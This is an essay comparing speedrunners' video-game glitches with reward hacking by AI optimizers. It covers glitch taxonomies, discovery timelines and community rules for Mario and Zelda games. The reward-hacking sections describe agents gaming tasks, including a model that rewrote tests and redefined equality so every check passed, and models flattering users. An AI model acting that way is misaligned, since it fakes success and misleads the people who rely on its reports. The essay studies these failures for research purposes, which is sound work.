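# What speedrunners' glitches show about the loopholes that optimizers find

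## What do speedrunners and reward-hacking AI systems have in common?

Speedrunning means completing a video game, or a set part of one, as fast as possible. Many of the fastest runs depend on glitches, which are behaviours that the game's developers did not intend and that a player can trigger. For instance, a runner might skip an hour of play by moving a character through a wall that the level designer meant to be solid. Players have hunted for glitches since the 1990s, and for many popular games they have recorded who found each one and when.

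People who train AI systems give them a score to maximise, and sometimes a system reaches a high score in a way that defeats the trainers' purpose. This is usually called reward hacking. Speedrunning glitches and reward hacks both arise when a search finds something that the rules allow but their author didn't intend. Speedrunners have documented many glitches in detail, so their record might help to predict which flaws AI systems will find, and in what order.

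### Speedruns and their categories

*We Call This Controller Skip* (Cook, Charity and colleagues, 2025), an overview of speedrunning for AI researchers, traces the hobby to the 1990s, when games began to time their players. *Doom* came with target times for each level. It could also save a run as a small file containing only the player's inputs, which other players could load and watch inside the game.

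Times are comparable only if runners agree on what they are timing, so each game's community sets up categories. *Your first speedrun*, a beginner's guide on the leaderboard site speedrun.com, defines the category as the goal and the sub-category as the ruleset. The best-known category is Any% ("any percent"), in which the runner may finish the game by any means the community's rules allow. Finishing usually means reaching the credits or the last point where the player has control. A 100% run also requires most of the optional objectives; in *Super Metroid* that means every item. *Super Mario 64* has categories for 120, 70, 16, 1 and 0 stars. Players normally need 70 stars to reach the last level, so the 16-, 1- and 0-star categories exist only because people found ways past that check.

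Other categories ban certain techniques. "No Out Of Bounds" bans any technique that takes the character outside the space of the level, and "glitchless" bans all glitches, which is hard to write as a rule. In *Twere Well It Were Done Quickly*, Ricksand looks at the glitchless rules for *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time*, where the community concedes that it cannot say exactly what a glitch is. Instead, it votes on techniques and keeps a list of which are allowed and which are banned.

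Ricksand borrows the YouTuber EZScape's distinction between a glitch, which is an unintended mechanic with an unintended result, and an exploit, which is an intended mechanic with an unintended result. Runners of *Ocarina of Time* sometimes use an exploit by killing their own character, who then respawns at a fixed place closer to the next objective. The programmers intended death to send the character there, but they didn't intend players to use it as a shortcut.

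Ricksand shows that treating a game's code as its rules can't settle such cases, because nothing a player can do in the game would break those rules. Glitches, exploits and cheat codes would all be allowed. Ricksand proposes allowing whatever fits the facts of the game's fictional world. A bomb blast may throw the hero across a gap, since bombs do that there, but the hero may not walk through solid stone. Ricksand admits that this leaves some cases open, and it doesn't cover abstract games that have no fictional world. Any workable line between allowed and forbidden play seems to depend on what the game's makers meant, or at least on what the game conveys about how its world works.

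A specification gap is a difference between what a program, rule or score permits and what its designer meant. If someone can use the gap to score better without doing what the designer intended, it is a loophole. The wall that lets a character through is a loophole, and so is the convenient death. *Celeste*, a game about climbing a mountain, has a smaller one. Its spikes are meant to block the way, but they kill the character only if the character is moving towards them. A player can therefore come up through the spikes from below, touch the floor beneath them, regain the ability to dash in mid-air, and jump onward.

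Runners combine such tricks by routing, which means choosing the order of events and techniques that makes the whole run fastest. A loophole's value depends on what comes after it, so a new trick can upset an old route. Cook and colleagues mention a skip in *BioShock* that saved time but left the player without a certain skill, so runners had to replan later levels.

### Tool-assisted runs and the public record

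A tool-assisted speedrun, or TAS, is a run that its author builds frame by frame in an emulator (a program that imitates the console) and then plays back. A frame is one still image, and *Super Mario Bros.* shows about 60 of them a second. TASVideos, an archive of such runs, describes the main tools. Save states let the author return to an earlier moment and try again. Frame advance moves the game forward one frame at a time. Memory viewers show the exact values that the game stores, such as the character's speed. According to *The Gold Split #18*, a column on speedrun.com, making one TAS can take weeks, months or even years.

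People make tool-assisted speedruns (TASes) by hand, and Cook and colleagues stress that no AI search guides them. A TAS marks the best a human could do in theory, since anyone who beat it could record their inputs as the new TAS. In a few games, humans have come very close. Kotzer (2026), in *Mario-Dressed Speedrunner Breaks World Super Mario Bros. Record On Halloween Stream*, reports that the runner Niftski came within two frames, or about a thirtieth of a second, of a perfect run.

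Speedrun.com hosted over 5.4 million runs in 2025 and had 2.4 million registered users, according to Cook and colleagues. *Super Mario 64* alone had 49,013 runs there in June 2025, which Guinness World Records' *Most speedrun videogame* lists as the most for any video game. Runners usually submit a video with their time, and volunteer moderators check it. On TASVideos, the site's own judges review each submission before it is published. Darkman425 (2026), in *Load State*, counted 62 publications in September 2026.

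TASVideos stores each run as a sequence of key presses. These files are unusually good evidence, because anyone with the same game and a faithful emulator can replay them and see whether the trick works. Communities document the glitches themselves in guides, forum threads and wikis, where they explain how to perform a technique and often credit its finder.

Parts of this record are hard to search or copy, and some of these problems are recent. Much of the technical knowledge is now on Discord, a chat service whose contents web search does not reach. まみむめRTA's *RTAの攻略情報が消える？* (2026), an article from a Japanese speedrunning news site, covers a Reddit thread in which runners asked communities to stop keeping their resources on Discord. In October 2026, speedrun.com changed its terms of use. According to まみむめRTA's *RTAの歴史が危機に？* (2026), the new terms ban scraping and AI training, and they drop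 the Creative Commons licence that let others reuse the leaderboard data. The company had tried to remove the licence in 2021 but backed down after protests. Huiberts, a member of the community, writes in *Community and Company* that the groups for individual games are now looking for other places to host their leaderboards. Anyone can still watch the runs, but it has become harder to copy the whole database and count what is in it.

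### Reinforcement learning and reward hacking

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts in an environment, such as a game, a simulated robot's surroundings or a computer with files on it. Its policy is the rule that chooses its next action based on what it observes. In current systems, the policy is usually a neural network. A reward function turns the outcome into a number, called the reward. After each batch of attempts, the training procedure adjusts the policy to make actions that led to high reward more likely.

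A language model is a neural network that learns to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. Developers turn one into an agent by connecting it to tools, so it can run commands, edit files, read the results and choose its next step until the task is finished. They also train many agents with reinforcement learning, for example on programming tasks where the reward depends on whether automatic tests pass.

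In an invented example, a firm trains a warehouse robot to put parcels on shelves and gives it one point each time a shelf's scanner reads a parcel. Carrying a parcel across the floor takes 40 seconds. Early in training the robot moves more or less at random, and once it fumbles a parcel in front of the scanner, which reads it twice and so gives the robot two points. The next training adjustment makes fumbling slightly more likely, so it happens again, and the points add up. By the end of training the robot stands at one shelf and waves the same parcel past the scanner every two seconds. It gets twenty times as many points as it would by shelving parcels, while the other parcels stay on the floor.

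Reward hacking occurs when an AI system scores well by exploiting flaws in its objective or evaluation. Lecture slides from the University of Illinois describe it as maximising reward without necessarily achieving the designers' goals, and also call it "specification gaming". Poor performance alone, such as a robot moving slowly between shelves, does not qualify. Kotaku quotes Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who has collected examples for years, as reserving the term for behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions".

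The forum post *Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes two things that the term covers, which often occur together but need not. In what the post calls misspecified-reward exploitation, training on a reward function produces a policy that does well on that function but badly on the reward the developers would have wanted. The parcel robot is an example, and diagnosing it requires knowing what the robot was trained on. In "task gaming", a model cheats at a task described to it in words, for example by rewriting the tests it was supposed to pass.

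Models can game tasks because their training reward was flawed, but they can also do it without a flawed reward. The post cites experiments in which models began to game tasks after training on documents about reward hacking, and others in which they did so even though the training labels were perfect. A flawed reward can also teach a model behavior other than task gaming, such as flattering its users, which involves no cheating at a stated task.

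An AI system can search for loopholes during training or while working on a new task, and the difference matters for a comparison with speedrunners. A training run may go through a vast number of attempts and reinforce whatever earns reward. An agent given a new task may try only a handful of ideas, but it starts with everything it learned beforehand.

### Where the two cases line up, and where they do not

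An optimizer is any process that searches for higher scores, and an evaluator is whatever assigns the score.

| | Speedrunning | Reinforcement learning | Language-model agent on a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizer | a community of players | the training run | the agent |
| Environment | the game's code | a game or simulator, or a computer | the files and tools within reach |
| Evaluator | the timer | the reward function | tests, or a model acting as judge |
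| Intent at stake | the developers' | the developers' | the user's |

*Speedrun ruiner research idea*, another forum post, proposes software that would detect glitches in the memory of any game, on the theory that the same tool would then catch AI systems breaking their training environments. It gives a 25% chance that such a tool could be built and a 50% chance that the methods would transfer well to AI training. Like the *Ocarina of Time* voters, the tool would have to distinguish playing very well from breaking the game, and it must not punish skilled play. One commenter objected that if training can teach a system to recognise such a fuzzy line, developers could apply that training directly to the system they care about and skip the glitch detector.

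Speedrunning differs from reward hacking in who approves of the loophole and how it comes to light. In Any%, other runners, moderators and the audience hope to see a runner go through the wall. The glitch goes against only the intent of the developers, who may have sold the game decades ago, and some developers even add timers and other features for speedrunners. A reward hack, by contrast, defeats the purpose of the person who set the task. Runners therefore have every reason to show off a new loophole, while outsiders learn of a reward hack only if someone notices that the good score doesn't reflect success at the intended task.

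Cheating in speedrunning resembles reward hacking more closely than using glitches does. In 2025 Speed Demos Archive, an older record site, took down a *Diablo* record after a team of tool-assisted speedrun makers showed that the video combined recordings of different characters and different versions of the game. The video had passed the site's checks, which served as the evaluator, but it violated the intent of the other runners.

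Speedrunners and reward-hacking AI systems also differ in what they can act on. A runner may act only through the controller. Even the tool-assisted speedrun of *Super Mario World* that writes new instructions into the console's memory does so entirely with button presses. Runners of *Resident Evil 7* change the frame-rate limit several times during a run, but only through the game's own settings menu.

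AI systems that play games have often had less freedom than speedrunners. Cook and colleagues note that researchers tend to give them a fixed list of sensible moves, and that one *Mario* competition asked its agents for a decision only 25 times a second, too seldom for a trick that depends on a single frame. A language-model agent may have much more freedom, including the ability to edit the tests used to check its work. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* describes a model that redefined what "equal" meant for the object it returned, so that every comparison with the right answer came out true. The closest equivalent for a speedrunner would be changing the clock, which no leaderboard accepts. These differences in access may well affect which loopholes each finds first.

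Nobody has a complete list of the loopholes in a large program, so the records for both speedrunners and AI systems show only those that someone found. We can still ask whether the order in which optimizers find loopholes depends more on the loophole or on the searcher. If it depends mostly on the loophole, for example on how many exact steps it takes to reach, AI systems should find loopholes in roughly the same order as speedrunners did. If the searcher matters more, an agent might find in an afternoon a flaw that took players twenty years, yet miss one that players found in the first week.

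## What kinds of glitch have speedrunners found?

Speedrunners usually name a glitch after what it lets them do, such as pass through a wall or arrive in the wrong level, while software engineers sort flaws by the programming mistake that causes them. The players' names are a good guide to how useful a glitch is in a run. How hard a glitch is to find probably depends more on the mistake behind it, and two glitches that look alike on screen can come from different mistakes.

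### The players' own classes

In a clip, the character passes through something solid. Near the end of World 1-2 in *Super Mario Bros.*, Mario can crouch and jump into a brick wall, and if the player presses left at exactly the right moment, the game pushes him out on the far side. Clips seem to be very common. Backus (2025), in *Investigating the Prominence and Severity of Bugs and Glitches Within Games*, watched an hour of recorded play by one streamer, split between two games, and saw clipping more often than any other fault. In one of the games, the players mounted a gun turret on a truck, and the truck began to sink into the ground.

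Out-of-bounds glitches let the player leave the level. *Why we glitch* (Meades, 2013) draws on eighteen months spent among groups of glitch hunters on the Xbox 360. One of the hunters' videos, from *Duke Nukem Forever*, shows a player driving a monster truck into a tunnel wall. The truck flips up through the rock and lands outside the level, where some of the scenery has "Fake Background" written on it.

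In a sequence break, a player does things out of the intended order or skips a step that the designers thought was compulsory. The term comes from players of *Metroid Prime*, who found a way to collect two pieces of equipment before fighting the monster that was supposed to come first. Some sequence breaks don't need a glitch. Ricksand notes that in *Ocarina of Time*, a player can reach some high ledges early just by jumping from the right spot.

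In a wrong warp, a door, pipe or other transition leads somewhere it shouldn't. Runners of *Ocarina of Time* found one that goes from the first dungeon to the last, and the first record to use it beat the previous one by almost 12 minutes. *Super Mario Bros.* has a wrong warp just beyond the brick wall in World 1-2, where a pipe leads to "World -1". The game stores this world's number as 36, but tile 36 is blank, so the screen shows nothing in front of the dash.

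Memory corruption means making the game overwrite or misuse its stored values. If players can control the result precisely enough, they reach arbitrary code execution (ACE), which TASVideos defines as manipulating a game's logic and memory until the console carries out instructions the player chooses. The runner SethBling used it to finish *Super Mario World* in 45 seconds without completing a single level. In the first level, SethBling jumped and threw shells so that objects stopped at exact pixel positions. The game stores those positions as numbers, and together they formed an address in memory. SethBling then triggered a flaw in the way the game loads objects, which made the console jump to that address and run the closing credits.

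These classes overlap, and one glitch often makes another possible, as the clip in World 1-2 does for the wrong warp. Meades's glitch hunters instead grouped glitches by the part of the game that fails: its graphics, player movement, level boundaries, processes, logic, or the player's abilities.

They also ranked glitches by how much advantage they give and how visible they are. A glitch that is neither advantageous nor visible is a triviality, though hunters still record it in case it leads to something better. One that is both is a "game-breaker". In *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2*, an online shooting game, for example, a player could prime an explosive, switch to a missile launcher and then get killed, which blew up every opponent nearby, even those behind cover. Within two weeks, the publisher forced an update on all players, which cost over $40,000. Publishers seldom patched older games,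 so runners can still use the game-breakers in them.

### Sorting glitches by the mistake behind them

Forward, Limmer and colleagues tried to identify the programming mistakes behind the glitches in four Mario games (*Super Mario in the Pernicious Kingdoms*, 2024). They took 237 glitches from the Super Mario Wiki, where fans describe each one and usually link to a video of it. They reproduced all but three of the glitches in the three older games. They lacked the skill to perform the glitches in *Super Mario 64*, so they relied on other people's demonstrations.

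The paper gives each glitch a code from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of the kinds of mistake that make software fail, and adds new codes for glitches that fit none of the existing ones. It groups the resulting 32 codes using an older scheme called the Seven Pernicious Kingdoms, which has eight groups despite its name. The glitches fall into six of them.

| Group | *Super Mario Bros.* (1985) | *Super Mario Bros. 3* (1988) | *Super Mario World* (1990) | *Super Mario 64* (1996) | All four |
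|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time and state | 9 (28%) | 22 (41%) | 14 (39%) | 62 (54%) | 107 (45%) |
| Errors | 4 (12%) | 11 (20%) | 6 (17%) | 25 (22%) | 46 (19%) |
| Input validation and representation | 16 (50%) | 15 (28%) | 5 (14%) | 6 (5%) | 42 (18%) |
| Code quality | 2 (6%) | 5 (9%) | 9 (25%) | 5 (4%) | 21 (9%) |
| Environment | 1 (3%) | 1 (2%) | 2 (6%) | 16 (14%) | 20 (8%) |
| Misuse of a function | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 (1%) | 1 (under 1%) |
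| Total | 32 | 54 | 36 | 115 | 237 |

Time-and-state mistakes happen when a program does things in the wrong order or loses track of the state something is in. They include incomplete cleanup, where the game fails to reset something, which was the most frequent code in the whole study, with 32 glitches. In *Super Mario Bros. 3*, a player who uses a warp whistle while Mario is on a boat can afterwards walk him across the sea, presumably because the game never resets the value that lets him move over water.

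The "errors" group covers situations that the programmers didn't plan for. In *Super Mario 64*, a dinosaur called Yoshi stands on the castle roof. If the player gets it to step onto a sloping part of the roof and then talks to it, it may run off the roof or disappear, or the game may crash. Forward and colleagues think games are especially prone to such oddities because developers want them to keep running whatever the player does. Most other software can reject a strange request or shut down, but a game that shut down would destroy the player's progress. So the game keeps running in a state nobody designed, which runners exploit.

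Input validation and representation glitches happen when a program accepts values without checking them, or stores numbers in a form too small for them. For example, a player in *Super Mario Bros.* who has 128 lives and loses one gets a "game over". Forward and colleagues write at one point that a third of the glitches belong to this group, but they count 42 of 237, or 18%.

This group falls from half of the list for the 1985 game to 5% for the 1996 game, while time-and-state mistakes rise from 28% to 54%. The paper suggests that Nintendo's programmers made fewer basic mistakes by then because they had more experience and better tools. The games had also grown. *Super Mario Bros.* has just over 8,000 lines of code, leaving out data, whereas a fan reconstruction of *Super Mario 64* has over 600,000. A bigger game has more things to keep track of and more ways for them to interact.

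Nearly half of the 237 glitches come from *Super Mario 64*, so that game strongly affects the overall percentages. In the other three games combined, time-and-state mistakes account for 37% of the glitches and input validation mistakes for 30%.

Seven of the codes were new, and together they cover 58 glitches, or about a quarter of the list.

| New weakness | Glitches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bad boundary definition | 20 | Mario jumps off a boundary wall onto a castle roof that should be out of reach |
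| Correct but surprising behaviour | 14 | Mario enters a pipe too early in a scrolling level and dies after going in |
| Entity limit | 9 | The game runs out of room for new objects, and an enemy becomes invisible |
| State exit too early | 5 | Mario gets off a shell the instant he gets on, and the level's music restarts |
| Incorrectly shared behaviour | 5 | A flying bullet acts like a moving platform |
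| Improper correction of illegal state | 3 | The game tries to push Mario out of a wall and pushes him through it |
| Failure to recheck a condition | 2 | A growing vine stops for good if the player scrolls it off the screen |

Forward and colleagues point out that most of these have counterparts in ordinary software. Any program can run out of room. An office program will then typically slow down or fail, but in a game a piece of the level may go missing and let the player through. Bad boundaries are more specific to games, since few other programs have a character moving around a space.

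"Correct but surprising" is an odd entry in a list of software weaknesses, because in these cases the code probably does what its programmers wanted. In the pipe example, it is even fair that Mario loses a life for running too far ahead. These cases resemble the exploits described earlier, such as dying on purpose to avoid a walk, and checking the code against the programmers' instructions would not reveal them.

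### Three glitches step by step

The wall jump in *Super Mario Bros.* is possible because, in each frame, the game adds Mario's speed to his position before checking whether anything is in the way. If he is moving towards a wall, this puts him slightly inside it, and the game then moves him back out. When the player presses the jump button, the game checks for a block directly under Mario and lets him jump if there is one. The wall is made of individual bricks, each with a top surface, so for a single frame Mario's foot can be inside the wall and resting on a brick. If the player presses jump in that frame, the game starts the jump before moving him out.

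The MIPS clip in *Super Mario 64* works because the game checks Mario's position before it moves him, and not afterward. MIPS is a yellow rabbit that Mario can catch and carry. The player picks up the rabbit and stands with Mario's back against a locked door. The game confirms that Mario is within bounds, and the player then puts the rabbit down. The model of Mario holding MIPS is bigger than the ordinary one, so the game shifts him a few pixels backwards, and it doesn't check his position again. The shift pushes him into the door and through it, into a part of the castle that should stay shut until he has made more progress. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

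A race in the same game has the same kind of flaw. Koopa the Quick, a turtle, races Mario to a flagpole. The race begins when Mario comes near him, but the clock doesn't start until Mario is on the ground. Players found a chain of cannons that keeps Mario in the air all the way to the flagpole, so the clock starts only when he lands there, and he wins in zero seconds.

"Parallel universes", also in *Super Mario 64*, come from the way the game stores numbers. It stores Mario's position as a floating-point number, which can be very large, but converts it to a 16-bit integer when it looks for the floor beneath him. That integer can only hold the 65,536 whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767, so a position outside that range wraps around to one inside it. Ukikipedia, a wiki about the workings of the game, gives the example of a coordinate of 40,000. The game subtracts 65,536 and looks for a floor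 at −25,536. If the level has a floor there, Mario can stand on it, even though he is really at 40,000, in what should be empty space.

The result is a grid of invisible copies of the level, 65,536 units apart. According to Ukikipedia's *Parallel Universe*, the copies have no walls or objects, because the game shortens the numbers only when it looks for floors and ceilings and uses the full position for everything else. The pannenkoek2012 Wikia, a fan site named after a well-known analyst of the game, attributes the flaw to programmers who never expected Mario to stand so far from the centre of the map.

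The expectation was reasonable, since Mario can reach parallel universes only at extreme speed. Forward and colleagues say that building up that speed takes 12 hours, which makes the trick useless for an ordinary speedrun, but players use it in challenges where they try to press as few buttons as possible. Parallel universes also tend to crash the real console, and TASVideos describes a tool-assisted run whose makers took precautions against this that made the run slightly slower.

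The programmers had written a check for all three situations. The wall jump gets past its check because the game reads Mario's position before correcting it, and the MIPS clip works because Mario moves after the check. Parallel universes work because the check uses a shortened copy of the number that stores his position.

Some flaws have no use so far. *Super Mario 64* has a rolling log that normally moves a little from side to side. GamesRadar reports that a player found a way to move it using rounding errors, which occur because the game stores the log's speed more precisely than its position. Repeating a 34-frame loop 2.8 million times, which takes 36 days, makes the log drift through a cliff. This is a specification gap, but it isn't a loophole until somebody finds a way to save time with it.

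### How far to trust the classification

Forward and colleagues inferred the causes of the glitches from how they look in play. Versions of the source code for some of these games are online, either reconstructed by fans or leaked, but the researchers relied on their own knowledge of programming instead. They acknowledge that they may have misclassified some glitches as a result. For instance, they placed none in the group for faults in how parts of a program fit together, and they think some of the glitches they filed under "errors" may belong there.

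One author coded the three older games and another coded *Super Mario 64*. They later merged their codes in discussion with a third author, but the results still seem to reflect who coded which game. All 17 time-of-check flaws are in *Super Mario 64*, while all 14 synchronization flaws, in which two parts of the game fall out of step, are in the older games. Both codes belong to the time-and-state group, so swapping one for the other wouldn't change that group's total.

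The change of author can't entirely explain the fall in input-validation mistakes, because their share also fell across the three games that one person coded, from 50% to 28% to 14%. The rise in time-and-state mistakes is less certain. Their share in those three games rose from 28% to 41%, then fell to 39%, and it is above half only in *Super Mario 64*.

The percentages also cover only the glitches that players found and thought worth describing on the wiki, and the games surely contain others. Not all the listed glitches save time. The list includes music that restarts too soon as well as clips that skip half the game.

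Four Mario games from one company are also a narrow sample. The researchers looked quickly at *Super Mario Maker 2*, a 2019 game that imitates the older ones without sharing their code, and found that fans had listed similar clips and problems with slopes. The team has since turned to Pokémon games, according to the University of Bristol's *Super Mario hackers’ tricks could protect software from bugs, study finds*.

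Two older studies covered more games in less depth. Bainbridge and Bainbridge (2007) collected 751 glitches from 155 games and assigned a cause to 580 of them, using ten codes in three categories. As Forward and colleagues describe them, these causes are broad, and one, "bad code", covers much of what the Mario study was meant to break down.

Lewis, Whitehead and Wardrip-Fruin (2010) used players' YouTube videos to sort bugs by how they appear. They mainly separated faults visible in a single moment, such as an object where no object should ever be, from faults that only show up over time, such as an event that the game breaks off partway.

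The three studies still have two classes of glitch in common. The first is characters and objects in impossible places, which Forward and colleagues match to their bad boundaries. The second is the strange things a game does when a player puts it in a situation that nobody planned for. Speedrunners call this "jank", and Forward and colleagues half-seriously suggest that engineers adopt the word.

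The kinds of bug a study finds also depend on its sources. *We'll Fix It in Post* (2021), a study of the notes that developers publish with game updates, found fixes for bugs that the YouTube taxonomy had no category for, and argued that videos and players' complaints miss subtler bugs. *Know Your Bugs* (Coppola, Fulcini and Strada, 2024) surveyed research on automated game testing and identified 26 kinds of issue. Speedrunners' lists probably miss subtler bugs too, since nobody has a reason to write up a flaw that changes nothing a player can see.

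### Rules that try to state the intent

Every glitch on these lists is there because somebody judged that the developers didn't intend it. When a community bans glitches from a category, it has to turn that judgement into a rule.

A "No Out Of Bounds" rule bans the character from leaving the level, but it misses some glitches and is unclear about others. SethBling's *Super Mario World* run corrupts the game's memory from inside the first level, so the rule would not stop it. The MIPS clip starts and ends in rooms that the designers built, so a moderator would have to decide whether the moment inside the door counts as out of bounds. Some communities avoid the general question by banning one named glitch and allowing the rest. *Players' Perception of Bugs and Glitches in Video Games* (Backus, 2025) mentions such categories.

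Hemmingsen (2020, *Sport, Ethics and Philosophy*) observes that what it means to have "completed" a game depends on the community and the category. If completion means reaching the credits, then a run that makes the console jump straight to the credits has completed the game.

General definitions of a glitch tend to rely on another word that is just as hard to define. For example, the TASVideos page on *Super Mario 64* calls an action a glitch if it abuses the game's mechanics and a trick if it doesn't. The page says these definitions apply only there, since other people may disagree.

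The glitchless rules for *Ocarina of Time* contain one general principle: "If the means are not a glitch, neither are the ends." A runner who uses an allowed jump to reach a late area early may therefore stay there. The principle settles many cases, but the community still has to vote on which means count as glitches. Voters haven't agreed on a single answer, and Ricksand notes that the glitchless category has two versions, one of which allows techniques that the other forbids.

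What ordinary players would assume doesn't help much in deciding what counts as a glitch. *Ocarina of Time* has a dungeon full of solid-looking walls that the player must walk through to progress, even though most people would assume that the hero can't walk through a wall.

Ricksand also considers ideas from the philosophy of sport. Interpretivists hold that a sport has underlying principles, such as the skills it is supposed to test, and that these should guide its rules. Applying this view to each mechanic of a game would ban clips, but it would also ban many other tactics. Runners could no longer take a little damage to run straight across lava, since lava is meant to be avoided, and they could no longer die on purpose to get a free trip across the map.

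A comparison with deliberate fouls comes closer to separating cheating from other tricks. A basketball player who fouls on purpose expects the referee to see it and accepts the penalty, whereas a cheat hopes to escape notice. The runner who dies on purpose is like the fouling player, because the trick works only if the game registers the death. In *The Wind Waker*, another Zelda game, a player can let the hero's health fall to zero and pick up a healing item before the game registers it. Ricksand counts this as cheating, along with clips, because both depend on something the game's checks miss. By that standard, the wall jump and the MIPS clip would also count as cheating.

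This distinction doesn't always hold. Many exploits don't require the runner to accept a penalty, and some break no identifiable rule. For instance, runners of *Ocarina of Time* often walk backwards because it is faster than walking forwards.

That leaves agreement among the players, as in the *Ocarina of Time* votes. Ricksand objects that nobody has grounds to criticise an agreement that rests on nothing else. The agreement can also change, so a run might set a record under one version of the list and be invalid under the next.

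## Which glitches were found within days, and which took decades?

A glitch's discovery lag is the time from the game's release to the first documented performance of the glitch. In a few heavily played Nintendo games, the lags range from two days to forty years. Glitches in the same game had the same players looking for them, so if one took ten years longer to find than another, a lack of attention to the game is unlikely to be the reason.

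### Fourteen dated glitches

Lags given in years are differences between calendar years. The last column counts the conditions that must all be met for the glitch to work, apart from being in the right part of the game. These counts are based on descriptions published by players and journalists. They are minimums, because a description may leave out something its author takes for granted.

| Game and release | Glitch | First documented performance | Lag | First use in a record run | Class | Conditions |
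|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ocarina of Time* remake (5 November 2026) | Actor jump | 7 November 2026 | 2 days | November 2026 | Player movement | 3 |
| *Ocarina of Time* remake | Mid-air item swap | 8 November 2026 | 3 days | No date reported | Player movement | 2 |
| *Ocarina of Time* remake | Minigame Escape | By 27 November 2026 | At most 22 days | None reported | Sequence break | 1 |
| *Ocarina of Time* remake | Bottle Out of Bounds | By 27 November 2026 | At most 22 days | None reported | Out of bounds | 2 |
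| *Ocarina of Time* (1998) | Ganondoor | 2012 | 14 years | 2012 | Wrong warp | 2 |
| *Ocarina of Time* | ACE through file names | By January 2020 | 22 years | January 2020 | ACE | At least 2 |
| *Super Mario World* (1990) | ACE | 2012 (TAS) | 22 years | 2012 (TAS) | ACE | At least 2 |
| *Super Mario Bros.* (1985) | Wall jump | By April 2007 | At most 22 years | April 2007 | Player movement | 3 |
| *Super Mario Bros.* | World 4-2 wrong warp | By April 2007 | At most 22 years | April 2007 | Wrong warp | 1 |
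| *Super Mario Bros.* | Bullet Bill glitch | By June 2014 | At most 29 years | June 2014 | Clip | 3 |
| *Super Mario Bros.* | Flagpole glitch | September 2016 by hand, earlier in TASes | At most 31 years | October 2016 | Clip | 2 |
| *Super Mario Bros.* | "Lightning 4-2" | 2018 in theory, 2021 in an attempt | 33 to 36 years | September 2023 | Wrong warp | 4 |
| Japanese *Super Mario Bros. 2* (1986) | ACE | March 2025 | 39 years | Spring 2025 | ACE | 5 |
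| *Super Mario Bros.*, disk version (1986) | ACE | Early 2026 (TAS) | 40 years | None, since it is slower | ACE | 10 |

The two 2007 dates for *Super Mario Bros.* reflect the rules of record-keeping more than how long the glitches took to find. The earliest recorded speedrun of the game is from 1999, and Twin Galaxies, the organisation that kept the early records, banned glitches. The wall jump and the World 4-2 wrong warp entered the record when the runner andrewg submitted a run to Speed Demos Archive, which allowed glitches. Someone may have done a wall jump many years earlier without leaving a dated record.

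The wrong warp in World 4-2 requires Mario to be only 20 pixels further forward on the screen than he should be, which players achieve by bumping him into objects while he travels backwards. The game stores a single destination for its pipes and vines and updates it as the player moves through the level. The shift lets Mario reach a certain pipe while the game still has an earlier vine's destination in memory. The pipe then takes him to the warp zone, and he skips the slow climb.

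Runners kept improving this glitch for sixteen years. Their original method took three bumps, and a harder one took two. In 2018 HappyLee, who makes tool-assisted runs, worked out a still faster version, later called "Lightning 4-2", but runners thought it was too hard for a human. KingOfJonnyBoy then found another way to do it, with one bump and a wall jump. Niftski first tried it in a run in 2021 and set a record with it in 2023. Runners spent the later part of those sixteen years practicing, since everyone involved already knew the trick existed.

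Runners also knew about the flagpole glitch before they could perform it. If Mario touches the flagpole at the end of a level while he is slightly inside the block beneath it, the game skips the animation in which he lowers the flag. TAS makers used this while human runners believed that nobody could do it in real time. A glitch hunter known as sockfolder published a workable method in September 2016, and a runner used it in a record run the next month.

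### The first month of the *Ocarina of Time* remake

Nintendo released a remake of *Ocarina of Time* for its Switch 2 console on 5 November 2026. The next day, the runner gymnast89 reached the credits in about four and a half hours, according to *Speedrunners Didn't Take Long To Find New Ways To Break Ocarina* (Norman, 2026). The most useful early glitch appeared a day later, when Zfg, a well-known runner of the 1998 game, stood near a magic bean flower with the camera at a particular angle and made the hero, Link, shoot into the sky.

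Players soon found that other objects worked too, and named the trick actor jumping. *Springen in Ocarina of Time Remake biedt speedrunners nieuwe manieren* (Hendriks, 2026) describes one way to do it. The player stands on an object that can move, such as a chest or a gravestone, shoots it, and presses the lock-on button during its animation. The game then throws Link into the air, often high enough to pass over whole sections.

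On 8 November, players showed a second way to stay in the air, by repeatedly switching between two items after jumping. *Speedrunners Are Breaking Ocarina Of Time Remake In Wild Ways* (Kotzer, 2026) describes runners testing the menus and inventory to see what would break. By the same day, Zfg could beat the Shadow Temple as child Link, although the dungeon is meant for adult Link. One obstacle still prevented anyone from using this in a run.

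Most of these tricks were new because they rely on features the 1998 game didn't have. The original had neither a jump button nor the menu that players cycle through to stay in the air (Grayson, 2026, *Inject Ocarina Of Time Remake Speedruns Straight Into My Veins*). In the remake, Link can also step inside open chests, which turned out to be good places for an actor jump. Players also found an early wrong warp that relies on automatic saves, which the original lacked. They trigger it by reloading one of these saves during the escape from the last castle.

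Some classic tricks also seemed to carry over. Kotzer cites the Hookshot Jump, which uses Link's grappling chain to bound over buildings. The Hookshot Jump may be partly new, though, since Grayson describes a hookshot trick that players combine with the new jump.

Several old tricks no longer worked. In the 1998 game, Link jumped automatically when he ran off an edge, and methods that relied on this had changed, according to GamesRadar+'s *Zelda*. Nintendo had also closed a loophole in a minigame where the player must pick three particular hens out of a flock before time runs out. For 28 years, players had carried all the birds into a corner before the clock started, according to Handheld Spot's *Zelda* (2026).

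Runners had built routes on the new glitches within three weeks, but Nintendo then removed many of the glitches in a late November update. The official notes mention one broken quest and "several issues". Gaming Reinvented's *Ocarina of Time Remake Update Fixes Speedrun Tech* (2026), an article from a small fan site, found that the update had also removed the actor jump, the automatic-save warp, a jump-slash trick that gave infinite jumps, and a way to hover forever by using a bottle in mid-air. On an updated console, runners could no longer match any of the records set so far.

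Two related glitches survived that update. In the first, the Minigame Escape, the player talks to the keeper of a treasure-chest game from as far away as he will respond, and can then walk out while the minigame is still running. Players used it to set up the second glitch, Bottle Out of Bounds. The player gets out of a scene in which a potion seller asks Link to catch an escaped insect, then later uses another insect somewhere else. This makes the seller appear there and pushes Link through the wall, which let players skip about 90% of the Shadow Temple.

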